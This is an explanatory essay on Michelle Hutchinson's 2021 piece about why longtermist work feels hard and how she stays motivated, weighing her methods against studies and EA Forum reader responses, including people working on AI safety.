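# Michelle Hutchinson on why longtermist work is hard and how she stays motivated

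## The 2021 essay and the difficulty it describes

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the name in 2017, and the idea gained support within effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Someone who acts on it may spend a career working on dangers that never arrive, for the sake of people who do not yet exist, while people alive today die of diseases that are cheap to prevent. In *Why I find longtermism hard, and what keeps me motivated*, Michelle Hutchinson (2021) wrote about her own experience of this difficulty.

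Hutchinson came to the subject through global poverty. She wrote her Oxford doctorate in applied ethics on how to set priorities in global health, and while completing it she handled the operational side of setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. She then ran Giving What We Can, whose members publicly promise to give at least 10% of their income to effective organisations. After that, she and the philosopher Hilary Greaves set up the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, where philosophers and economists would study how to do the most good with a given amount of resources. By 2021 she was head of advising at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people find careers in which they can do a lot of good. 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* now lists her as Director of Studio and Strategy; the Studio team makes the organisation's podcast.

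The essay came out on the 80,000 Hours blog on 22 February 2021 and also appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Hutchinson had covered the same ground in a conversation with the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, posted three months earlier as *Rob Wiblin and Michelle Hutchinson* (EA Global, 2020). In the essay she writes about her own case and says she does not speak for her employer. She is most troubled by people in poor countries suffering from preventable diseases, largely because she worked on that first, and she accepts that others may mind more about animals on factory farms. She also says that many people who try to put longtermism into practice struggle with it, including many she has worked with, but she bases this on people she knows and offers no survey. Her account of her own feelings is testimony that others cannot check.

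### The case she accepts

Hutchinson sets out the argument for longtermism in a few paragraphs, which she says are not meant to be rigorous. The argument is that the future of sentient beings could be unimaginably large, so even a very small chance of improving it in a lasting way is worth taking.

That step relies on expected value, which is the sum of an action's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. The paper then applies the same calculation to population. If humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and ten billion people live in each century, the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion, over 10,000 times the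 number alive today. Greaves and colleagues add a moral premise, which Hutchinson shares, that joy and pain matter equally whenever they occur. They conclude that in many situations the effect on the long-run future is the most important feature of what we do, a position they call strong longtermism. Hutchinson draws a more personal conclusion: she believes she ought to prioritise work on the long-run future.

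A vast future is relevant to a decision only if someone today can predictably affect it. Hutchinson names two ways to do so: preventing extinction and preventing lock-in, an event that fixes some feature of the world for a very long time, such as the rise of a totalitarian regime. Both fall under existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Greaves and colleagues explain what is special about such events with the image of a golf ball on a windy putting green. While the ball is on the turf, it rolls back and forth, so the effect of a push soon fades. If it drops into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is like the hole because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again.

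Hutchinson also thinks society is usually bad at handling these risks. Businesses have incentives to make money in the short run, politicians want to win the next election, and individuals plan badly even for their own futures. She therefore sees little reason to assume that somebody else is dealing with the risks.

Hutchinson never mentions AI in the essay. She pictures a man-made pandemic caused by reckless biowarfare, and the lock-in she has in mind is political. She imagines working to improve the representation of future generations in legislation, or adding to the good research on global priorities. She doesn't attach dates to any of these examples. Other longtermists were already giving AI a central place. Greaves and colleagues, writing in the same year, argue that advanced AI systems could come to make important decisions for governments and other institutions, and could last indefinitely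 because their code can be copied, so the values they start with might shape the future for a very long time.

### Why the case leaves her unmoved

Present suffering is visible, and much of it is preventable. People die because they lack cheap prevention and cures. Diseases that rich countries have eradicated still afflict millions elsewhere, and strong evidence shows that insecticide-treated bednets work against malaria. Meanwhile, many people in rich countries spend a good share of their income on things they do not need. Hutchinson finds it very hard to believe that she shouldn't be doing anything about this suffering. She reacts similarly to suffering close to home, such as homelessness in her town.

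Hutchinson finds it harder to put future people ahead of people alive today than to put people on the other side of the world ahead of people in her own country. One reason is that people born later can still help the future if she doesn't, but they can't save anyone who dies this year. The other is that incomes have been rising sharply, so people in the future will probably be far richer than people today and should need less help. A British donor who pays for bednets in the Congo moves money from rich to poor, but giving for the benefit of people in the year 2500 may well do the opposite.

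Hutchinson answers both points, as arguments, by citing the risks of extinction and lock-in, and she believes her answers. If everyone dies, no later generation will exist to take over the work or to be rich. If a totalitarian regime takes hold for good, later people will exist but may be very badly off unless someone acts now.

But these answers don't remove all of the difficulty. Hutchinson's thought about this year's deaths was that others can help the future, while nobody else can help the people dying now. The prospect of extinction defeats only the first claim, since no one can later help a child who dies of malaria this year. The answer about wealth is also partial, because it holds only if the catastrophe happens, and otherwise people in the future probably will be richer. Both answers also make the case for longtermism depend on events that may never occur, and Hutchinson's remaining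 complaint is that the case feels speculative. She says that only an even stronger duty could override our duties to people now alive. Someone who thinks of duty in that way can be persuaded that the future comes first and still feel that she is failing people in the present.

*Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) reports a similar gap between belief and feeling. Across four experiments, its 4,698 participants felt less empathy for a person suffering in the future than for one suffering now, even though they predicted that the pain would be equal. This makes Hutchinson's reaction look fairly ordinary, but it does not settle the cause, because the people she works for are uncertain as well as distant. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that people who favour near-term problems are showing a preference for more certain outcomes, which the researchers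 regard as a rational part of decision-making. Hutchinson's account fits either explanation. She writes that she cannot see future people in pictures, and does not know what will afflict them or whether they will ever live.

### Gambling with the lives of others

Her last difficulty is that her own efforts might not help. Even if the arguments are right, she might fail to bring about better representation for future generations or more priorities research, and these might change nothing even if she succeeded. Choosing such work over donating to bednets feels to her "uncomfortably like gambling with the lives of others".

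An invented example makes the remark easier to follow. Suppose that a donor has a sum of money that would save one life if spent on bednets. Spent on preventing a global catastrophe, the same sum would buy a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing 8 billion deaths, roughly the whole population of the world. The expected value of the second option is

8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 80 lives.

By that measure, the donor should choose the second option by a wide margin. But there is no outcome in which the donor saves 80 people. The donor has a one in 100 million chance of saving everybody. Otherwise the money achieves nothing, and the person whom the nets would have saved dies. Having many people place the same bet does not help much. If a million donors did so, with independent chances, a million people whom nets could have saved would die, and there would still be about a 99% chance that all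 the donations had achieved nothing.

Unlike an ordinary gambler, who stakes his own money, the donor here gives the same sum either way and risks the life of a stranger who never agreed to the bet. Counting future people increases the number of lives that might be saved, but not the chance of saving them. If the catastrophe would also end humanity, then on Greaves and colleagues' figure of 100 trillion expected people, the same tiny chance is worth a million lives in expectation, but the donor will still almost certainly save no one.

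The two options also differ in how well their effects are known. According to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, from August 2026, the charity evaluator and a co-funder gave $276 million for 92 million bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and expect them to avert roughly 67,000 deaths. That comes to about $4,100 per death averted. GiveWell's staff tested their assumptions against a national survey, which showed a fall in malaria infections close to what they had predicted. Nobody can test a 1 in 100 million chance that way. In the invented example, bednets are the better option if the true chance is below 1 in 8 billion, which would make the donor's guess more than 80 times too high. A guess about how one donation affects humanity's survival could easily be wrong by that much.

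Longtermists' estimates favour longtermist work far more heavily than this example does, but they have the same weakness. Greaves and colleagues suggest that £10,000 spent on AI risk could do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with about 4 lives if it went to the best health charities. The first figure depends on £1 billion cutting the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, which they say is an assumption and have not measured.

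The bednet side is less simple than it looks, as Hutchinson had pointed out in a podcast interview, Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris's *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (2017). She said that comparing one life saved from malaria with a pandemic averted centuries from now was an apples-to-oranges comparison. Saving a child today also affects the far future. The child may grow up and have children, or the parents might have had another baby if the first had died. A full calculation would have to include these effects, which the figure of one life leaves out.

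In the same interview she explained why an act that will probably make no difference can still be worth doing. Her example, which she credits to Greaves, is a supermarket that orders another 50 chickens whenever it has sold 50. A shopper who buys one chicken probably changes nothing, but has a 1 in 50 chance of triggering an order for 50 more, and should decide by expected value. So Hutchinson knew the standard reply to her worry more than three years before she wrote the essay, but it had not made the worry go away. The odds may be part of the reason, since someone who buys a chicken every week will probably trigger an order within a year, while someone who bets on a 1 in 100 million chance should expect never to see it pay off.

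Greaves, MacAskill and two other philosophers have since argued, in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), that people who want the world to go well should be wary of this kind of unease. They report anecdotally that many people prefer to fund poverty relief even when work on existential risk has the higher expected value, and that these people usually defend the choice as caution. They reply that this defence fails if the caution is about how the world turns out, and works only for someone who dislikes risk in the difference she herself makes.

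Such caution can also backfire. In *On the desire to make a difference*, a talk about the paper, Greaves describes two donors who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project is certain to save two lives, while a risky one saves either five or none. A single coin toss decides both risky projects, with one succeeding on heads and the other on tails. Together, the donors save four people if both choose safe projects and five if both choose risky ones, however the coin lands. If each donor wants to be sure of having achieved something, both may therefore choose the safe project, and one more person dies.

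This applies to Hutchinson only in part. She does talk of placing "a bet on being able to make a big positive difference", which is the thinking the paper warns about. But she is also uneasy about the people who lose if the bet fails. That worry doesn't arise in the coin example, where one of the two risky projects is certain to succeed, whereas work on existential risk has no such guarantee. Greaves and colleagues claim only that the cautious preference does not express pure benevolence, not that it is morally inappropriate. Hutchinson does not let that preference decide her career. She sides with expected value and works on the long-run future, and she has had to find ways to stay motivated while the discomfort persists.

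## Her methods for staying motivated, and where each can fail

Hutchinson describes seven things that keep her going, and her evidence for them is her own experience. Some help her work hard, while others help her check that she is working on the right thing. She needs both kinds, since a motivated person can spend years on something useless.

### Expecting the work to feel less urgent

Her first method is to interpret the discomfort in an encouraging way. She reasons that the more a problem grips people, the more likely it is that others are already tackling it, so the most pressing problems should feel less urgent than some others. Longtermist work feels hard in just this way, which encourages her. The argument depends on neglectedness, which is how little work or money a problem already receives relative to its size.

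This is a fair answer to someone who thinks that a problem can't matter much if it doesn't excite her. But it doesn't follow that a dull problem is likely to matter. Neglected problems may often feel dull, but so do many problems that people neglect because they are unimportant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone could work on any of 1,000 problems, of which 10 are pressing. Nine of those 10 feel dull, and so do 800 of the other 990. A dull problem picked at random then has a 9 in 809 chance of being pressing, or about 1.1%, compared with 1% for a problem picked from the whole list. Dullness is almost no help in finding a pressing problem, so the case for a problem's importance has to rest on other evidence.

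Gripping problems can also remain underfunded, as malaria prevention does. A more serious risk is that people who expect the right work to feel uncomfortable will no longer treat discomfort as a warning that they're doing the wrong work. One commenter on the 80,000 Hours essay, who had struggled with the same pull towards present suffering, wondered whether the discomfort might be a sign that the work doesn't fit one's personal ethics. The commenter had often learned something about their own moral intuitions by examining what made them uncomfortable.

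Whether the reader is right depends on the source of Hutchinson's discomfort. If she feels it only because she cannot see future people, she can reasonably set it aside. If she doubts that the work will succeed, she can investigate that as a factual question. If she believes that nobody should gamble with strangers' lives, she disagrees with the expected value argument itself, and facts about neglectedness won't resolve that disagreement.

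In *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt, who posts as owencb, recommends investigating such doubts. He had been talking to a respected professional in existential risk who, like Hutchinson, did not feel moved by the work in the way that poverty or animal suffering moved them. Although Cotton-Barratt thinks that protecting humanity from such risks should be one of the top priorities of our time, he encourages people in this position to name, discuss and write about their fears. One reason is that people who use arguments to override their gut are unlikely to keep good track of which tasks matter most. The other is that the results are useful to everyone, since other people should hear the objection if it has merit, and those who share it can see why if it is wrong. He suspects that people forget this with existential risk because they know it only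 through explicit arguments, not first-hand experience. He would most like to see more people explore their doubts about AI, which he regards as the most serious source of existential risk.

An anonymous reply to Cotton-Barratt gives an example of what such an examination can reveal. The writer worked on reducing animal suffering and was considering a move to AI safety, but after about a dozen conversations with people in that field still had no gut feeling that the move was right. This was because they judge outcomes by pleasure and suffering, and they doubted that a future in which AI follows humanity's present values would be better than the alternative, given how little people care about animals and might care about digital minds. Others will dispute that judgement, but it is a moral disagreement, and the writer would have missed it if they had attributed their lack of gut feeling to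 neglectedness.

### The pull of a good team

Being part of a team she respects and cares about makes the most difference to Hutchinson's day-to-day motivation. She wants to make her colleagues happy and not let them down, so she finds it easy to work hard. They needn't share her values. If she were earning to give (taking a job for the salary so she could donate from it), she expects colleagues who cared about doing the job well would help her a great deal.

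In *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022) studied something close to this. They recruited groups of four people who already knew each other, asked each member to rate privately how close they felt to the other three, and averaged the ratings into a group score. The members then played a game in which each chose an effort level. Each player's payoff depended on their own choice and on the lowest choice in the group, so one person's low effort could reduce the payoff for everyone else. Across six experiments, including a preregistered replication, groups with low scores usually fell quickly to the worst outcome, while groups with high scores typically did better. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the least close groups were almost certain to be at minimum effort by the last round, while the closest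 groups almost never were.

Gächter and colleagues call these results correlational, and choosing an effort level in a game is very different from doing a year of research. Hutchinson credits her wish to please her colleagues, but the study's exploratory analysis found that closeness worked mainly through what players believed the others would do, and much less through concern for the others' payoffs. If the same is true in offices, a team may help partly because each person expects the others to work hard.

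Friends can also slow each other down. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009), in *Social Incentives in the Workplace*, combined one firm's records of individual productivity with information about who was friends with whom. A worker produced significantly more beside friends who were abler than she was, and significantly less beside friends who were less able, than she did with no friends beside her. This was true even though neither the work nor the pay scheme made one worker's results depend on another's. Workers who were abler than their friends gave up about 10% of their earnings. So Hutchinson's condition that she must respect the team matters a good deal.

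Even an excellent team only gets people to work hard on whatever the team is doing. In her example of earning to give, her colleagues would motivate her without caring where the money went. If a team's project turns out to be poor, not wanting to let colleagues down becomes a reason to stay with it.

### Doubts at set times

Hutchinson's third method is to voice any intuitive worry that she is working on the wrong thing and debate it with people whose values are similar to hers. This helps her tell which of her views merely feel right and which she can defend. She also keeps reading arguments for working on other problems. She thinks this is particularly important for counterintuitive beliefs, because she can't rely on her gut feeling to tell whether she is getting carried away. She already feels off course, and would feel that way whether she had gone slightly too far or much too far.

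People who share her values are easy to debate with, but they may also share her blind spots, and those who made the same career choice have a stake in the answer. The reading helps with this only if she considers the opposing arguments fairly. She could instead debate someone who chose differently, such as a colleague from her years in global health.

She also limits the questioning, because doing it continuously would be disorienting and demotivating. She suggests doing it before a new project or a significant change of direction, although she enjoys following new arguments on the EA Forum in between. Seth Herd, who works full time on existential risk, made a similar point in reply to Cotton-Barratt. He guesses that most people working on AI alignment spend too little time on strategy, while others are so taken up with their doubts that they get little done. He also thinks the situation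 is too complex for analysis ever to settle those doubts. Another commenter more harshly compared airing one's doubts to rage therapy, in which people scream and hit things because they wrongly believe it will get rid of their anger. That commenter would rather people reminded themselves that such doubts are normal, which is close to Hutchinson's first method and has the same weakness.

Hutchinson developed the idea of deciding in advance in her November 2022 post *In favour of 'personal policies'*. A personal policy is a rule for a difficult recurring decision, so that she has to make it only once. She used to feel guilty about working at weekends, when she thought she should be with her son, and equally guilty about not working more. A colleague helped her settle on a typical week of five and a half days, which could vary between five and six, and she felt less guilty about both. She keeps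 a list of her policies and reviews them.

A rule about when to doubt can give the same relief, but it suits only decisions that come up repeatedly. News that a project is failing or doing harm differs from a recurring doubt, and a researcher who saves all her questions for the next project will respond to that news too late.

### Promises

As a member of Giving What We Can, Hutchinson has pledged 10% of her income to the organisations she believes can most effectively improve the world, and she keeps to that pledge. She usually gives a little more. Some goes to an animal welfare organisation to offset the meat she eats, and some to global development, typically the Against Malaria Foundation, because she hates the idea of doing nothing about global poverty. These extra donations let her act on her feelings about present suffering without changing where the 10% goes.

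A promise like this helps only if people keep it. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, used the organisation's donation records to estimate how many pledgers still record gifts as the years go by. With t as the number of years since the pledge, the fitted curve is

share recording a gift = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t.

The share starts at 59%, drops to 44% a year later and is about 29% after five years, close to where the curve flattens out. Those who keep recording gifts give a fairly steady amount, averaging about $8,500 a year.

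Pledgers do not have to record their gifts, so some who record nothing may still be giving. To check, Whitfield's team followed up 50 people who had recorded nothing for 2023 and had ignored an earlier survey. Only six reported an amount, and all six said they had donated nothing to highly effective charities that year. Two others said they had donated but did not say how much. If these few replies are typical, only about 40% of active pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. Most of those who replied said they meant to give in future or had lacked the income, so people who miss a year have not always abandoned the pledge.

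Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, from June 2026, found that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had estimated, but that those who stay give more over time. People who had first taken a trial pledge were much more likely to keep up the full one. The trial may have prepared them for it, or it may have filtered out people who would have dropped out later.

None of these figures come from an experiment comparing people who pledged with similar people who did not. Whitfield estimates that about a third of pledgers' donations happened because of Giving What We Can, based on their own guesses about what they would otherwise have done. So the pledge probably changes what some people give, but many pledgers stop recording gifts within a few years. Hutchinson used to run the organisation and may well be more committed than most members. The records also concern money, and nobody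 has used them to test whether a pledge keeps people motivated in their jobs.

### Picturing the harm

Hutchinson has mixed feelings about her fifth method, imagining a future harm in concrete terms. For example, she might imagine that a man-made pandemic wipes out humanity and the reachable universe then stays empty of intelligent life for eons. This helps her grasp the harm intuitively and reminds her that future harms will be as real to the people who suffer them as present harms are now. Coleman and DeSteno found that people feel less for those who suffer later, and a vivid picture might partly offset that.

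Hutchinson worries that the future could go wrong in many ways, and that focusing on one could change her actions in ways she did not intend. Someone who pictures a pandemic every morning may come to favour jobs in biosecurity over work against a lasting totalitarian regime, without learning anything new about either. Picturing a good future instead, with flourishing beings spread across the universe, would avoid some of this. Hutchinson finds that less motivating, partly because she thinks living beings have a far greater capacity for pain than for pleasure.

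EA Forum users discussed a broader version of the problem in July 2022, under a post that called for more "emotional altruism". Its author thought that many people want to do good because of strong feelings, and wanted the movement to talk about those feelings more and to use stories, art and film. People would draw motivation from emotion but choose what to work on by careful reasoning. One commenter doubted that people could keep the two apart, and worried that they might drift, probably without noticing, towards causes that inspire awe about the future and away from those that involve distressing suffering. Another user suggested choosing the cause first, by reasoning, and only then looking for parts of it that stir the emotions. That order keeps emotion from swaying the choice of cause, but people may still prefer the projects within it that offer the most striking images.

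None of the most relevant studies tests whether picturing a catastrophe keeps people working to prevent it. The closest is *Responsibility to future generations*, a 2024 paper on climate change, whose final study compared five exercises with a control condition. The exercises included writing a letter, reflecting on one's own legacy and reading a text about longtermism. All five increased people's sense of responsibility to future generations and their intentions to act for the environment, but most of the effects were small, and only the letter increased donations to charity. The study did not measure anything like persistence in a career.

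Imagining frightening outcomes may also discourage people. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) reports a US survey in which a third of respondents felt the world would end in their lifetimes, and says such beliefs affect people's sense of agency when facing war or climate change. Imagining the end of the world as an exercise is different from believing it will happen, but the difference shrinks when the danger seems close, as it did to Hutchinson by the time of *Feelings about the end of the world* (2026).

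### Company, and the one thing she is sure of

With all these techniques, Hutchinson finds it helps to be around people who think in similar ways. They can suggest what has worked for them, and she feels relieved that she is not the only one who finds it hard. She finds such people in the EA community, online and in the local groups she has usually been lucky enough to live near. This kind of support has to come from people who have the same difficulty, whereas colleagues can motivate her without sharing her outlook.

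Such a group can reassure its members too much. If everyone feels the same unease and carries on, a newcomer may conclude that carrying on is right, though she has only learned that it is common. Cotton-Barratt similarly worries that a community which encourages people to take explicit arguments seriously can accidentally discourage them from taking anything else seriously. The risk is smaller if members also spend time with people who examined the same doubts and left for other work.

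When she is really struggling, Hutchinson goes back to the one thing she is sure of, that she cares about people in the future just as she cares about people now. She would send a bednet to protect a baby not yet conceived, and she would train a paediatrician now to help children decades from now.

These examples make a good case that a person's date of birth should not decide whether she matters. They do much less to justify work on existential risk, which may help nobody. Bednets and paediatricians reliably help children, whenever those children are born, so the help in both examples is about as certain as help for someone alive today. A person can care about future people as much as Hutchinson does and still conclude that a particular longtermist project has no real chance of benefiting them, or that training paediatricians would help them more. Hutchinson's certainty that future people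 matter gives her a reason to keep looking for ways to help them, but she could cite it just as sincerely in support of a bad project.

### A year-long project

Some of the methods might work together. Suppose a researcher is about to spend a year studying how governments could detect an engineered pathogen early. She first spends a week writing down her doubts. She can't picture anyone she would be helping, she feels bad about not working on malaria, and she suspects that no health agency will want her results. She puts the first doubt down to distance and sets it aside. She debates the second with a friend who works on malaria, and still thinks the project is worth a year. The third is a factual question, so she writes to several agencies, and two are interested.

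She then makes a rule that she will stop or change the project if neither agency has agreed to try her method by the end of month six. She gives a copy to her friend, who has no stake in the project, so that she can't quietly relax the rule later. She puts new doubts on a list, which she will review at month six and again in the last month. But she will deal at once with any sign that the work could do harm, for example by helping an attacker.

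She also takes a trial pledge for the year. She gives £4,000 of her £40,000 salary to whatever she thinks will do the most good and another £400 to bednets, both by standing order so that she doesn't have to decide again each month. On Mondays she tells two colleagues what she plans to finish that week. Once a month she has dinner with a few people who find similar work hard, one of whom has since left the field.

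At month six the list has 11 entries. Eight repeat the same thought about malaria, mostly written after she read the news, and none adds anything to what she discussed with her friend. Two are complaints about a slow dataset. The last is a note that one agency has dropped out and the other will try her method only if she can make the test much cheaper. By her own rule she has to stop or change course, so she spends the remaining six months working on a cheaper test.

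## How readers received the essay, including those concerned with AI risk

The essay did well on the EA Forum. A listing of Forum posts from February 2021 gives it 228 points and 17 comments. Its score was the highest of the 50 posts listed between 10 and 23 February, and the next highest was 147. Votes from established users count for more than votes from newcomers, so the score does not show how many people upvoted the essay. It also does not show whether readers agreed with Hutchinson's conclusion or were just glad that she had admitted to the difficulty.

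The essay won second place, worth $300, in that month's EA Forum Prize. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which Hutchinson had helped set up, ran the prize to encourage the kind of writing it most wanted on the Forum. Judges did not vote on posts by their colleagues, and Wiblin, one of the judges, cast no votes that month.

In *EA Forum Prize*, Gertler (2021), one of the judges, praised the essay for treating weak motivation as a practical problem. Gertler had previously thought that people could only read more philosophy and hope to find an argument that sank in. Even that seemed awkward, because people generally shouldn't try to talk themselves into one side of a debate. Hutchinson instead tried to understand her emotions and beliefs and work out which she could endorse on reflection. Gertler also admired how much advice she fitted into a short essay, and could imagine people in her situation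 rereading it in difficult times. The judges had no data on whether the advice works for anyone else.

EA Anywhere, an online EA group, later held a discussion of the essay. In the invitation, the group mentioned a suspicion that longtermists are untroubled by present suffering and just enjoy abstract maths, and gave Hutchinson as a counterexample. Forum users linked to the essay in 13 other posts and comments over the next three years. Italian and Japanese translations appeared on the Forum in 2023, but they have one and two points, so they may not have had many readers there.

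### Readers who felt the same, and one who objected

Hutchinson had said that many people trying to put longtermism into practice struggle with it, and the comments add a few more examples. 80,000 Hours' director of strategy wrote that almost everything in the post could also describe their experience, and said so for readers wondering whether Hutchinson's attitude was common at EA organisations. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one of her colleagues, and readers who find longtermism easy had less reason to comment.

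Another reader, Jmd, did not fully agree with longtermism and was confused that everyone else seemed to accept it so easily. Jmd was relieved to learn that even people surrounded by like-minded colleagues find it hard, and that beliefs within the community vary. If people who struggle keep quiet about it, each may think they are the only one. An admission from someone in Hutchinson's position can correct that impression, though it doesn't show whether Jmd's doubts about longtermism itself are justified.

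One donor found it hard to consider moving donations from global poverty to longtermist work, because it felt like taking something away from people who need it now. Longtermists had often seemed to the donor to lack this feeling. Learning that Hutchinson has it, and prefers long-term work anyway, made the move easier to consider. This is a sensible reaction if the donor had suspected longtermists of overlooking the people who would go without help. But the donor did not always find the arguments for longtermist work persuasive, and Hutchinson's honesty about her feelings doesn't make those arguments any stronger.

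A commenter who had spoken with senior people in global health thought the difficulty Hutchinson described was common in charity generally. At a 2019 panel on long-term and possibly speculative spending, such as preparing for pandemics, one panellist called such spending important but insisted on also investing in "the things that are killing them today". The commenter added that covid-19 had since shown the value of the less motivating, long-term choice.

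The example helps to separate two parts of Hutchinson's problem. Many of the people pandemic preparation would protect are already alive, so the panellist's reluctance can't be due only to the distance of future generations. It is also hard to let someone die of a known disease to guard against one that may never come. But Covid-19 is a case where the danger did come, and a fair test of preparedness would also count the money spent on threats that didn't.

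Only one reader asked Hutchinson not to work on "longtermist" issues. This commenter said she was right to feel the pull of present suffering, and linked to a short book for the reasons instead of giving an argument. The commenter went further than the reader who wondered whether discomfort might be a warning, by treating her feeling as correct.

Hutchinson addressed the milder version in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode released in early 2022. Wiblin asked her whether a lack of gut motivation should make people doubt the philosophy. She said it probably should, because moral arguments also rest on intuitions, and that it gave her a reason to check the reasoning more carefully. She did so and found no justifiable reason to value people less because they live later. She compared the feeling to caring more about her little sister's troubles than a stranger's in the same city, which she doesn't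 take as evidence that her sister is worth more. Like her example of a bednet for a baby not yet conceived, the comparison supports only the claim that future people matter, not the claim that her work will reach them.

### Projects that help both now and later

Some readers thought that Hutchinson didn't have to choose between helping people now and helping in the long term. One had supported new reversible male contraceptives and better voting systems, which can help people soon and keep helping for as long as they are used, whereas a charity that hands out consumable goods has to keep buying more. The commenter added that working on such projects also helps with motivation, because people have a good chance of seeing some results in their own lifetimes. The commenter responded to the objection that these things might happen anyway by saying that bringing them forward still helps everyone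 who would otherwise have missed out.

One reader replied that where civilisation ends up probably matters much more than how fast it gets there. If a new contraceptive arrived in 2030 instead of 2040, the extra ten years of use might do a great deal of good, but the world may look much the same by 2100 either way, whereas preventing extinction would change every later century. The reader allowed for two exceptions. Faster development might let humanity spread into space sooner and reach more resources in the end. It might also lower existential risk by easing international tensions, or raise it by leaving less time to prepare for each dangerous technology.

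A project can have lasting effects without being a good longtermist project. Someone who chooses such a project for the pleasure of seeing results may give up some of the long-run benefit Hutchinson is aiming for, though that may still be the right choice for a person who would otherwise burn out.

### AI safety for the sake of people alive today

One commenter wrote that some people find it motivating that work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) probably saves lives in the present generation more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities do. AGI is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The commenter made the same claim for alternative foods, which people could produce if a disaster ruined normal harvests, and for preparing to cope without electricity or industry.

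If this is true, much of Hutchinson's conflict disappears, because the choice that is best for the future is also best for people now. Whether it is true depends on numbers that nobody knows well. On the figures that Greaves and colleagues assumed, £10,000 would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, and only those people count, the expected benefit of £10,000 is

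8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000,000 = 0.8 lives.

The same sum would save about 4 lives through the best health charities. On that assumption, AI safety does far more good than those charities if future people count, and a fifth as much if they don't. The commenter could still be right, but only if the money reduced the risk more than five times as much as Greaves and colleagues supposed. A commenter in a separate online discussion cited an older model in which saving a present life through AI safety costs anywhere from $16 to $12,000. GiveWell's figure for bednets, about $4,100, falls inside that range.

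With a favourable answer, Hutchinson would still feel that she is gambling, but she would no longer think that she is sacrificing living people for people who may never exist.

The person who replied to the AGI comment found the claim plausible and had given a large part of their 2020 donations to ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global disaster, though they gave for longtermist reasons. They still urged caution and linked to two posts. One warns of "surprising and suspicious convergence". The best option by one standard is seldom the best by another, so people who chose AI safety for the sake of the far future should be wary if they then find that it is also the cheapest way to help people today. The other post warns against taking expected value estimates literally, because a very high estimate based on thin evidence is more likely to be badly wrong than a modest one based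 on trials.

In *convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a Forum user who doesn't share this suspicion collects many weak arguments that it would be unsurprising if the two outlooks recommended the same things. The user describes the post as vague musings and doesn't claim that the two outlooks do agree, which would take more data to show. If the user is right, people shouldn't dismiss an overlap just because it is convenient, but those who claim one still have to show that it exists.

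Some people in AI safety were never longtermists, so they have no conflict with longtermism that the overlap would need to settle. One of them said so in a November 2023 discussion with Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, and expected there to be more such people. Barnes thought the main question was whether impartial donors who put almost no weight on longtermism would do more good by giving to AI and other catastrophic risks than to animals or global health. If not, Barnes couldn't see why they shouldn't give to animals or global health instead. The question is less decisive for Hutchinson, who accepts the longtermist case and would have a reason to do the work however the present-day comparison came out.

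### What moves people who work on AI

Few of the essay's commenters say they work on AI, and people who comment on Forum posts are not a representative sample of any field. In July 2021, a Forum user asked a more direct question: what emotionally motivates people working on AI safety and other existential risks? The user suggested curiosity, a deep sense of the consequences, or social motives such as status and belonging to a group. The answers have the same limits as the comments on the essay. Of the five people who replied, one was a colleague of Hutchinson's who linked to her essay, and another said they did not work directly on existential risk.

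The reader whose answer was closest to Hutchinson's account half-jokingly put their motivation at 50% status, 45% intellectual curiosity and 5% consequences. More seriously, they said they believed the research was important in the grand scheme of things, but got through an ordinary day by thinking that they had decided to do it and should get to work. When they occasionally became very unmotivated, they thought about what was at stake and about the respected people who had told them the work mattered.

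Hutchinson's motivation also has layers. Her colleagues keep her going on most days, and when that isn't enough she returns to her concern for future people. At that point, this writer also relies on the judgement of others. Relying on respected people is reasonable if each has examined the question, but much less so if they are mostly relying on one another. Hutchinson's essay hardly mentions curiosity, which the writer rated so highly, perhaps because research differs from giving careers advice.

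A second person said they were perhaps a quarter of the way to being emotionally driven to prevent the worst AI failures, and wanted to go further. They thought this would give them more focus and weaken social motives they didn't fully endorse. The questioner had feared taking on so much responsibility, but this person had not found it overwhelming so far.

In another Forum discussion, someone struggling with a longtermist project asked how people keep going when perhaps only their grandchildren will benefit, and gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, as an example. One answer recommended a method that Hutchinson doesn't mention, which is to celebrate immediate progress, such as a published paper or a new colleague. This gives people something to enjoy during a long project, but a team can publish papers and hire staff for years without making a catastrophe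 any less likely.

Kat Woods, who worked on AI safety at an organisation called Nonlinear, has had almost the opposite experience to Hutchinson's. She was always surprised to hear people say that AI safety convinced them but didn't move them. She explained why she finds it so compelling in a post that Amber Dawn Ace wrote up from her ideas, which was not a reply to Hutchinson. Woods had started in global health, where even an extremely successful career might cut infant mortality in one country by a percent or two. Animal welfare had left her crushed by the suffering that would remain. Advanced AI revived her childhood hope of changing the world on a large scale, and she finds it awe-inspiring to try to build something that could surpass people in goodness as well as intelligence.

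Woods also feels less torn between causes. When she remembers poverty or cancer, she now thinks an AI with the right values could fix it, so these reminders motivate her, whereas they used to distract her. Hutchinson could not take comfort in this so easily, because no later AI can help the people who die this year. Woods is also assuming that the AI will turn out well, which safety researchers are still trying to bring about.

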